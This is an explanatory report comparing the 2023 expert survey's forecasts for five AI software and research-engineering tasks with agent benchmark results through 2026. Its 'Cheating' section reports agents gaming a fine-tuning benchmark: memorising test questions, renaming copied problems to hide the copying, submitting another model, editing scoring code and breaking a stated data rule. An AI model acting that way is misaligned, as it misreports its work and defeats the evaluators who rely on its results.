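# The 2023 expert survey's forecasts for AI software and machine-learning engineering, compared with what AI agents have done

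## What the 2023 survey asked and how the answers became dates

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends to people who publish AI research. The group ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In much of it, respondents say when they expect AI to be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, and when they expect machines to outdo people at everything. In 2023 AI Impacts added seven tasks, five of them from software engineering and machine-learning research. AI systems now do a good deal of that kind of work, so those five forecasts are worth checking.

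Most of the systems in question are agents. An agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that it can carry out a task of many steps. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, including computer code. One of the five tasks involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to improve it at some task.

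The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October. The fullest account is the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025). They looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR), found 20,066 email addresses, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded. The researchers estimate that the questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes. To keep it short, they showed each person only four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates.

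### The five tasks

AI Impacts tried out the new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students and others before the survey, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records. The final wording comes down to this:

| Task | Starting instruction | Human input after that | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website | A set of specifications | None | A website, made from scratch, that can handle payments, with frontend, backend and secure payment integration |
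| Find and patch a security flaw | One sentence describing the task | None | A flaw found and patched in an open-source project with over 100,000 users |
| Fine-tune a language model | One sentence describing the task | None | An existing open-source model, downloaded and fine-tuned, that does better on a benchmark metric chosen beforehand |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | A study from a leading machine-learning conference | None | A replication that meets the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge |
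| Run a study and write the paper | One sentence describing a research question | None | A study that would inform the answer, and a paper good enough that a leading machine-learning conference could accept it |

The third column gives the autonomy condition, which is the same for all five tasks, but the success conditions vary a lot. Any security flaw counts, however minor, if the project is popular enough, and any improvement on the chosen benchmark counts for fine-tuning. The two research tasks use outside standards, one set by a reproducibility programme and the other by conference reviewers.

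None of the five tasks mentions cost or how often the AI has to succeed. They also lack the word "routinely", which appears in an older task on the list about proving publishable theorems. A respondent could therefore have pictured either a single success in many attempts or a reliable system, and the answers don't show which.

The other two new tasks were installing the electrical wiring in a new house and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, again with no further human input. The forecast was 17 years (about 2040) for the wiring and 27 years (about 2050) for the mathematics, which was the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

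### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible, not when someone would do it. Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year if it tried. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to try.

This makes it far easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. If a lab shows an agent replicating a conference paper in June 2026, after eight months of work, the task was feasible by October 2025 at the latest, when the lab started. It may have been feasible long before that if no well-funded lab had tried. A public demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date of feasibility. The lack of a demonstration is very weak evidence that a task was infeasible, since labs may have chosen to work on other things.

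### From 250 answers to one year

Half the respondents, chosen at random, got what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing: in how many years will the chance that AI can do this reach 10%, 50% and 90%? The other half got the fixed-years framing: how likely is it that AI can do this within 10, 20 and 50 years? Each person kept the same framing throughout the survey. Either way, a respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability.

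Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a type of curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points. Every such curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Its shape parameter controls how tightly the probability bunches around a typical date, and its scale parameter stretches the curve along the time axis. For each person, they chose the shape and scale that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

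The next step was to average the curves, year by year. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the task is feasible within t years of the survey, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to n respondents, the aggregate forecast is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the date that people usually quote is the point where F(t) reaches 50%.

That date is not the average of the respondents' individual 50% dates. For example, suppose there are two respondents, both with exponential curves (the simplest gamma curve, with shape 1). One reaches 50% at 3 years and the other at 15, so their curves are 1 − 2^(−t/3) and 1 − 2^(−t/15), with t in years. The average of those two dates is 9 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% at about 6.1 years, when the early forecaster is at 75.5% and the late one at 24.5%. By year 9 it is already at 61%. The late forecaster has more effect on the higher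 percentages. The averaged curve takes 16 years to reach 75%, while the early forecaster's curve takes 6. So the averaged curve can reach 50% fairly soon even when respondents disagree widely, and then take much longer to reach higher probabilities.

The aggregate forecast averages probabilities rather than years because some people give enormous numbers, which would dominate an average of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, looked at the raw answers on "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years. Where people typed "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. The exact figure hardly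 matters, because any number that large leaves the person near 0% at every date of interest. These answers still lower the average probability. If a tenth of the respondents say "never", the rest have to average about 56% before the aggregate reaches 50%.

### The dates

The aggregate forecast gave two of the five tasks, building the payment website and fine-tuning a language model, at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. Patching a security flaw also reached a 50% chance within ten years, but later than the other 32 tasks that did so in the journal article's chart of all the milestones.

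For the two research tasks, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in their preprint forecasts of 12 years for replicating a paper, or about 2035, and 19 years for running a study and writing it up, or about 2042. The preprint mistakenly puts "all but four" of the 39 tasks within ten years, but its next paragraph lists six that fall outside that range, including both research tasks. The journal version has the correct number, six.

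Each date is a single point on a probability curve, and Grace and colleagues describe the range of plausible dates as wide. They chart the span from 25% to 75% probability for each task but don't print the numbers. Anybody can compute the spans, because the raw answers are public and so is the code for Adamczewski's reanalysis, which Ben Weinstein-Raun announced in December 2024 in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Adamczewski's published results cover human-level AI and four occupations but not the software tasks.

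### How much the method matters

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but generally not all three. Adamczewski found that poor gamma fits tend to match two points and miss the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point in the examples shown. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor by this analysis, but the aggregate barely changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points.

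The choice between the mean and the median matters more. The forecast could use the middle respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. For human-level AI and the occupations, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, which makes early dates look less likely and narrows the overall forecast. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. If the same pattern holds for the five software tasks, the original method made very early feasibility look more probable than the middle respondent thought it was. This would work against the now common complaint that the forecasts were too late.

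The form of the question makes a bigger difference than either. For human-level AI, people given the fixed-years framing put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given the fixed-probabilities framing put it 17 years away. The groups were random halves of the same sample, so the gap can only come from the wording. The gap appears for occupations too. In Adamczewski's example of retail salespeople, a 50% chance of automation by 2043 was the median view under one framing but later than roughly 85% of the answers under the other. Grace and colleagues say in the preprint that they do not know which framing is more accurate, and they weight the two equally. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that they keep both forms because earlier rounds had shown how sensitive the answers are. That is a good reason to keep both, but it leaves unclear how to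 interpret a 50% year that blends two quite different distributions.

Another difficulty with the five tasks, which seems to have received less attention, is that the earliest date in the fixed-years framing was 2033, ten years out. A respondent who was nearly sure that AI would soon build payment websites might have answered 99% for 10 years and 100% for both 20 and 50 years. An exponential curve through 99% at year 10 reaches 50% at 1.5 years, in early 2025. A much steeper gamma curve, of shape 20, passes through the same point but reaches 50% at 6.2 years, at the end of 2029. The two curves are practically indistinguishable at 20 and 50 years, so the answers give almost no basis for choosing between them. For any task with a date near 2028, then, the half of the sample given this framing contributed information only about the 2030s and after, and the rest came from the shape of the gamma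 curve. The problem is smaller for replication and for writing a paper, since their dates, 2035 and 2042, lie inside the range that respondents considered.

### Signs that the answers do not hang together

AI Impacts kept all the tasks from 2016 on the list, whether or not its researchers thought AI had already done them. One is to write concise, readable Python code for a simple algorithm like quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, from a specification and some worked examples. By October 2023, ChatGPT had been available for almost a year and could write quicksort on request. The survey's version also requires the system to work out the algorithm from examples, but it is hard to believe that a leading lab could not have achieved this within a year. The aggregate forecast placed this task soonest of all 39, but still in the future. The method could not return "already done", because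 a gamma curve starts at zero probability on the day of the survey.

The forecasts for AI research are also inconsistent. Respondents placed the full automation of AI researchers' work later than high-level machine intelligence, which had its 50% point in 2047. But if machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, that includes the tasks of an AI researcher. The gap is larger for the automation of all occupations, which had its 50% point in 2116. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know why. They note that people may not think of a job as a bundle of tasks, that only the question on high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and that respondents may have answered whether anyone would automate a job rather than whether it could be automated. Different people answered the two sets of questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random,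 so this does not explain the gap.

For the five tasks, this is mostly a reason for caution about the latest dates. "Run a study and write the paper" was posed as a task and got a date of 2042, while the occupation that consists largely of this work got a later date than human-level AI. Respondents who think of the paper as a job will probably answer differently from those who think of it as a text to produce.

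*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts responds that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a mailing of this size, and that only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. That might matter because companies were building most of the strongest language models, although most of the traits the team checked had no significant link to the dates people gave for human-level AI.

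In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace advises treating the numbers as rough estimates. Grace considers them worth having because policy already depends on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

### How the 2016 forecasts did

Levermore (2023) checked the accuracy of the earlier 2016 survey's forecasts for narrow tasks by judging which tasks AI had publicly achieved by early 2023 and calculating a Brier score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, defines this score as the mean squared error of a set of probabilities. Each milestone counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between these values and the forecast probabilities. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and answering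 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The 2016 respondents scored 0.21, a little better than if they had given every milestone a 50% chance. Their forecasts implied that 9 milestones would be met by then, and Levermore counted 10. The forecasts showed no obvious lean towards too early or too late. If they had all been later by a factor of 1.5, the score would have been 0.26, and if sooner by that factor, 0.29. The margin is small, and changing the verdict on two milestones was enough to move the score from the 0.19 in Levermore's first version. The count also leaves out anything that a lab had achieved without announcing it.

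The 2022 survey makes this result less reassuring. AI Impacts asked a new sample about the same tasks that summer, about seven months before Levermore counted ten milestones as met. The aggregate forecasts still placed every task in the future, including those ten. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had moved to later dates and only 3 to earlier ones. The gamma curve explains some of this, as with the Python task, but it cannot explain why dates moved later, because the 2016 forecasts were fitted in the same way. Many respondents may not have known what systems outside their own specialty could do, or they may have read the tasks more strictly than Levermore did. Both explanations seem likely to some degree, and both would also apply to the five software tasks in 2023, making the forecast dates later for reasons that have little to do with how hard the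 tasks are.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the 2023 dates are still the only ones published for these tasks. Grace described the new results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, and the April 2026 review of forecasting methods still used the 2023 figures. The new results could show how the five dates moved over the year. A drop of several years would suggest that respondents were catching up with the state of the art.

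## Building a payment website and patching security flaws

### From a specification to a working checkout

An online shop is a typical payment website. Its frontend, which runs in the customer's browser, shows the goods and the checkout. Its backend runs on a server, stores the accounts and orders, and connects to a payment processor such as Stripe. When someone buys, the backend requests a payment session from Stripe for the right amount. The customer types card details into a form that Stripe supplies, so the card numbers never reach the shop's server. Stripe then sends the backend a message confirming the payment, and the backend must check that the message really came from Stripe before it marks the order as paid.

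An agent building such a site reads the specification, installs the software it needs, sets up a database, writes the pages and the server code, connects Stripe and starts the site. The better agents then test it in a browser.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task close to the survey's wording. The benchmark has 100 short, non-technical specifications for web applications, and an agent has five hours to build each one without human help. It gets an isolated environment with a terminal and a browser, and test versions of common services, including a Stripe account that moves no real money. A second agent then clicks through the finished site, following 6 to 23 scripted workflows, such as signing up and posting a comment. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps work, and an application's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

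In the March 2026 results, GPT-5.3-Codex came first of 16 models, with an average of 61.8% on the 50 test applications. The average hides a large drop for applications that take payments:

| Outside services needed | Applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 71.3% | 63.6% |
| Email | 4 | 55.0% | 46.3% |
| Stripe | 2 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Email and Stripe | 7 | 29.6% | 41.6% |

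Across the nine applications that needed Stripe, this works out to about 26% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nine is a small sample, but the drop is too large for chance alone to explain.

Among all the applications that started properly, the most common failure was a missing feature that the specification had asked for, which accounted for 46.7% of failed workflows. Broken sign-up, login or user roles accounted for another 20.4%, and rules that wrongly blocked a permitted action for 14.8%. Tran and colleagues don't break these figures down for payment sites. They found that models that used the browser more during development scored higher (a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models), which suggests that agents could have caught many of the failures by trying the site.

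Stripe's own benchmark tests the payment step more closely. Liang and Ho, in *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, describe 11 coding environments that Stripe had built by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four tasks that involved both frontend and backend work. In these tasks, an agent might have to replace an old card form with Stripe's newer checkout page, make a test purchase in the browser and submit the resulting session ID, which the grader can look up in Stripe's records. The agents start from an existing codebase, so the 92% is weak evidence of how well they would build a site from scratch. It is also an average score, and Liang and Ho count a mostly correct payment integration as a failure.

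Many of the agents' mistakes in Stripe's tests happened while they were checking their work. Some sent a request with a made-up customer ID, got an error back, and concluded that the code was working because the error looked right. One agent's click moved the cursor out of the payment form. It could no longer type and gave up, although reloading the page would have fixed the problem.

By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) with 83.5%, averaging about 40 minutes and $22 per application. In November, Vals AI had tightened the scoring to require every step of a workflow to succeed, and had added a second model to throw out failures that the evidence doesn't support. The net effect was to lower scores, so the rise from 62% to 84% probably understates the improvement.

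The leaderboard has no separate figure for payments. If the test set still has nine applications with Stripe and 41 without, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 90% on the 41, it must have averaged about 54% on the nine. This estimate is a guess, but it would fit a gap between the two groups that has narrowed without closing.

Models get an entire application right less often than these averages suggest. In the March results, only 8.8% of the applications built by the top five models passed every workflow, and Vals AI reports that even the current leaders don't consistently build applications that do.

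Stripe's staff have been enthusiastic about agents, with some reservations. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna wrote in mid-2026 that agents could now write code and integrate with services like Stripe's entirely by themselves. Banna leads a Stripe product for this purpose, which makes the claim somewhat less reliable. In its *Developer keynote*, Stripe complained that agents keep choosing an older, needlessly complicated way of taking payments that they learned from outdated training data. A technical adviser who reviews integrations for Stripe's large customers writes in Stripe's *Reading the signals* that AI-built payment flows pass the demo but still have gaps in the assumptions behind them about what the money is for.

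### Whether the code is secure

The survey task required "secure payment integration", but none of the scores above measure security. A site can take payments correctly and still let one customer read another's orders.

*BaxBench* (2025) tests this directly. Its 392 tasks cover 28 backend applications in each of 14 programming frameworks. The graders first check that the application works and then attack it with real exploits. In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working code in 62% of tasks, and the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. At least that share had security flaws, since the tests can only catch flaws exposed by the attacks they try. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) automatically generated new exploits for the same applications, and these flagged more programs as insecure than the handwritten ones had. Running the models as agents helped only slightly.

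In more recent results, the code works much more often and is somewhat more often secure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports results for the 28 applications, built in a single framework from instructions that didn't mention security. Of these, 26 worked, and 17 of those also withstood every exploit. About 65% of the working programs were therefore secure, compared with about half in 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures cover many more frameworks, including unpopular ones that models handle badly.

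Agents did worse on a harder test. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, took 150 vulnerabilities, most of them publicly recorded, and had agents rewrite the surrounding code from a description that never mentioned security. Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks. The six agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, so most of what they wrote worked but was vulnerable. Agents should do better on ordinary code, because every task came from a place where earlier programmers had made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the difficult ones.

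Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the other three models that Wu and colleagues retested gained about 16 points each. The survey's task also mentions security, so it resembles the version with this added sentence. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, likewise found that a general security instruction substantially improved backends that agents wrote from scratch.

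The remaining flaws are a particular problem for a shop. Agents do fairly well at defences that are part of writing good code, such as checking the bounds of a memory buffer, but badly at defences that depend on an unwritten policy. In the tests without a reminder, only 18% of attempts both worked and were secure when the issue was who may do what, and under 1% when it was which information to withhold. A payment form hosted by Stripe protects the card number but doesn't fix either problem.

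### Verdict on the payment website

By early 2026, agents could build a frontend and backend from scratch from a specification and connect them to a payment service in test mode without further human input, though not reliably. Given the results on Stripe's own tasks, at least one payment site was probably flawless, but the published averages don't prove it. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if a lab could get AI to do it within a year, so this task was probably feasible by early 2025, about three years ahead of the 2028 forecast.

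The main doubt is what "secure" covers. In the survey's wording it describes the payment integration, and a hosted checkout provides most of that security. Someone who applied the word to the whole website could fairly say that agents still fail too often at the end of 2026. Even then, the more lenient reading of the task requires only one success, and 17 secure backends out of 28 suggest that successes are common.

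### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Respondents expected the security task to take longer than the website, but still less than ten years. Finding and patching a flaw takes four steps. The agent first looks for suspicious code, by reading it or by running the program on unusual inputs. It then confirms the flaw by showing that it causes a fault, since false alarms waste the maintainers' time. Next it changes the code to remove the cause. Finally it checks that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

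Agents were good at patching security flaws before they were good at finding them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* scores the two tasks separately on 25 real systems. In its first published results, from 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of flaws when told what they were, but no agent found more than one in eight without a hint.

The clearest demonstration of AI both finding and patching flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software without human help. They found 54 flaws that DARPA had planted in the code and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

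These systems were far from being general agents that work from a one-sentence instruction. The teams had spent up to two years building them, combining language models with older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. DARPA also supplied small test programs that showed where input enters the code. But the survey's definition covers what a lab could build, so it allows for purpose-built systems. They fit the one-sentence description least well, though putting a system like this behind a one-sentence command would take little work.

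Team Atlanta, which went on to win the final, reported an even earlier case from the August 2024 semifinal, when its system found and fixed a previously unknown bug in SQLite. SQLite is a small database that comes with practically every smartphone and web browser, so it easily passes the survey's threshold of 100,000 users. The bug could crash the program, which is a fairly minor flaw, but the survey's criteria did not require a serious one.

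Google uses one system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite in 2024, before the affected code reached an official release. In August 2025 Google announced that it had found 20 more in open-source projects including FFmpeg and ImageMagick, which are both very widely used. Google said the agent found and reproduced each of them without human intervention, and a person checked the reports before they went out. CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in the six months to October 2025, and Google's researchers reviewed each one before it was submitted. Reviewing finished work doesn't obviously break the autonomy condition, as long as the reviewer doesn't send it back with corrections, but it does mean that the 72 include only the fixes that passed review.

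### What counts as a patch

The survey doesn't specify whether a project's maintainers have to accept the patch. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, shows that maintainers may reject patches that pass the tests. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for ordinary bugs and feature requests, along with human patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline. After the adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was still 24 percentage points below the share that passed the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the objections were about style, but in other cases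 the patch broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

METR does not call this a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Some evidence suggests that the problem persisted into 2026. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post about a benchmark by the company Cognition, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 met maintainers' standards on only 13.4% of the hardest tasks in June 2026. Those tasks are much harder than METR's, so the two figures can't show a trend.

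The code around a security fix may also be a bad example for the agent. Sun and colleagues removed security-critical passages from real C and C++ projects and had agents write replacements. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions were free of the original flaw 91% of the time when similar code elsewhere in the project was safe, but only 42% of the time when it was unsafe. Yet when asked to review their own faulty code, the agents spotted the flaw about 70% of the time. Agents can evidently recognize security flaws that they fail to avoid while writing, so a separate review step should catch many bad patches.

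### Verdict on the security flaw

The task was very likely feasible by August 2024, when a system found and fixed a real flaw in SQLite without human help, and the 2025 final of DARPA's contest leaves little doubt. DARPA announced the contest only in August 2023, so the teams needed about a year. By the survey's definition, the task therefore became feasible around the time respondents answered the questionnaire.

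A stricter reader could object that the contest systems had more to start from than one sentence. The date would then move to when a general agent first did the whole job from a short prompt, which is hard to determine but probably no later than 2026. A reader could also object that a flaw isn't patched until the maintainers release the fix. This is less persuasive, because the survey asked only what AI could do, and the answer would then depend on how busy the maintainers are.

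## Fine-tuning a language model and other research engineering

To complete the fine-tuning task, an agent only has to raise an open-source model's score on one chosen benchmark, and the tuned model can get worse at everything else.

The closest test is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gives an agent a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it follows instructions badly until someone trains it further. The test pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the results, notes that the rules allow no starter code and no human interaction, so the test meets the survey's autonomy condition.

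### What an agent does in ten hours

Rank and colleagues print a shortened log of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Before training, the agent tested the model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. The agent then searched the web for programming exercises to train on and wrote a training script. The script used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. It also removed exercises that shared a function name with a HumanEval problem.

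The first training run, on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again. The resulting model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing. After the agent downloaded the file, the model solved 28.7% of the problems. A last run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model usage.

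The agent fixed both of its mistakes here, and neither fix took much insight. Choosing a training method seems to be harder for agents. In the March 2026 results, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Several agents also stopped after two or three hours, although longer runs tended to score higher within each agent framework.

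*TrainExplorer* (2026) also finds that agents tend to stick with their first strategy, and that they often change several things at once and can't tell which one helped. Its system starts from a library of over 300 research papers and changes one part of the training pipeline at a time. With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, this raised the PostTrainBench score from 31.7% to 39.0%, so some of the weakness comes from how people set the agents up.

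### Cheating

The easiest way to raise a benchmark score is to train on the benchmark's own questions. PostTrainBench forbids this, and a language model checks the code and data from each run. If it finds cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score.

Checks of newly added agents produced 23 flags for contaminated data across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorize them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in March and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 abandoned training in one run and submitted the developer's own tuned model.

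Some of the cheating looks accidental. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service, but it did so at about hour seven. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

In the survey's task, the AI gets only a one-sentence description, which leaves little room for rules like these. When Rank and colleagues used simpler prompts in early trials, one agent edited the scoring code to inflate its result and another downloaded a model that was already tuned. Both would fail the survey's task. Training on the test questions is harder to judge. The survey's wording asks only for a fine-tuned model with a better score, but few respondents can have been thinking of a model that had memorized the answers.

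### Scores so far

The table gives average scores in percent across the four base models. The March 2026 figures come from Rank and colleagues and the November ones from *TrainExplorer*. The second column shows the untrained models' scores with a better prompt, one with worked examples and no chat formatting.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, better prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | GPT-5.6 Sol (November) | Developers' tuned models |
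|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
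| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The weighted average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own tuning produced little improvement, so AIME has about three times the weight of BFCL.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged only 9.9%, so scores rose almost fourfold in about a year. The early gains were less impressive than they look, because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and a better prompt fixes much of that without any training. In March, the models fine-tuned by Claude Opus 4.6 beat base models with the better prompt on only three of the seven benchmarks. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol's models beat them on all seven, mostly by wide margins.

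The developers' own versions are still well ahead on average, but agents have beaten them on single benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's version. This result calls for some caution, because the same agent often trained on BFCL's test data by mistake in other runs. The agent also had the advantage of training for one benchmark, while Google was building a general assistant, but the developers used thousands of hours of computing and the agent had ten.

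### Two older tests of research engineering

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning problems, including fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Agents and experts start from the same working solution and have the same amount of time to improve it. With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents tried ideas very quickly but benefited less from extra time than the experts did.

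OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in October 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The best agent at launch, based on o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. Rank and colleagues cite later work in which agents reached medal level in up to 47%. That result dates from 2025 and is probably well below what the strongest agents could do by late 2026. METR has since added RE-Bench to a larger set of tasks that it uses to estimate time horizons.

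### The time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. It pays skilled people to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. According to METR (2026), the task length t at which a model succeeds with probability p is

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

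where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls off. At p = 50% the bracket equals 1, so t is simply h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on shorter work.

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Version 1.1 of the measurement, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. Using it, METR estimated a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used, because doubling every seven months multiplies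 the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. Estimates this high are uncertain because METR has few tasks of that length and has had to guess how long people would need for some of them. In March 2026, METR also corrected its curve fitting, which had mistakenly included an extra penalty term that shifted the estimates.

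In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

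Fine-tuning for a benchmark is among the easier of these tasks because the agent can check its score at any time. The time horizon therefore predicts agents' performance on this task better than on most research.

### Evidence from inside the labs

AI companies test their models on research engineering before release. In one recurring test, Anthropic has each new model make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert over 40 hours.

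Both results concern well-defined tasks with a score. It is harder to tell how much faster the research itself has become. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

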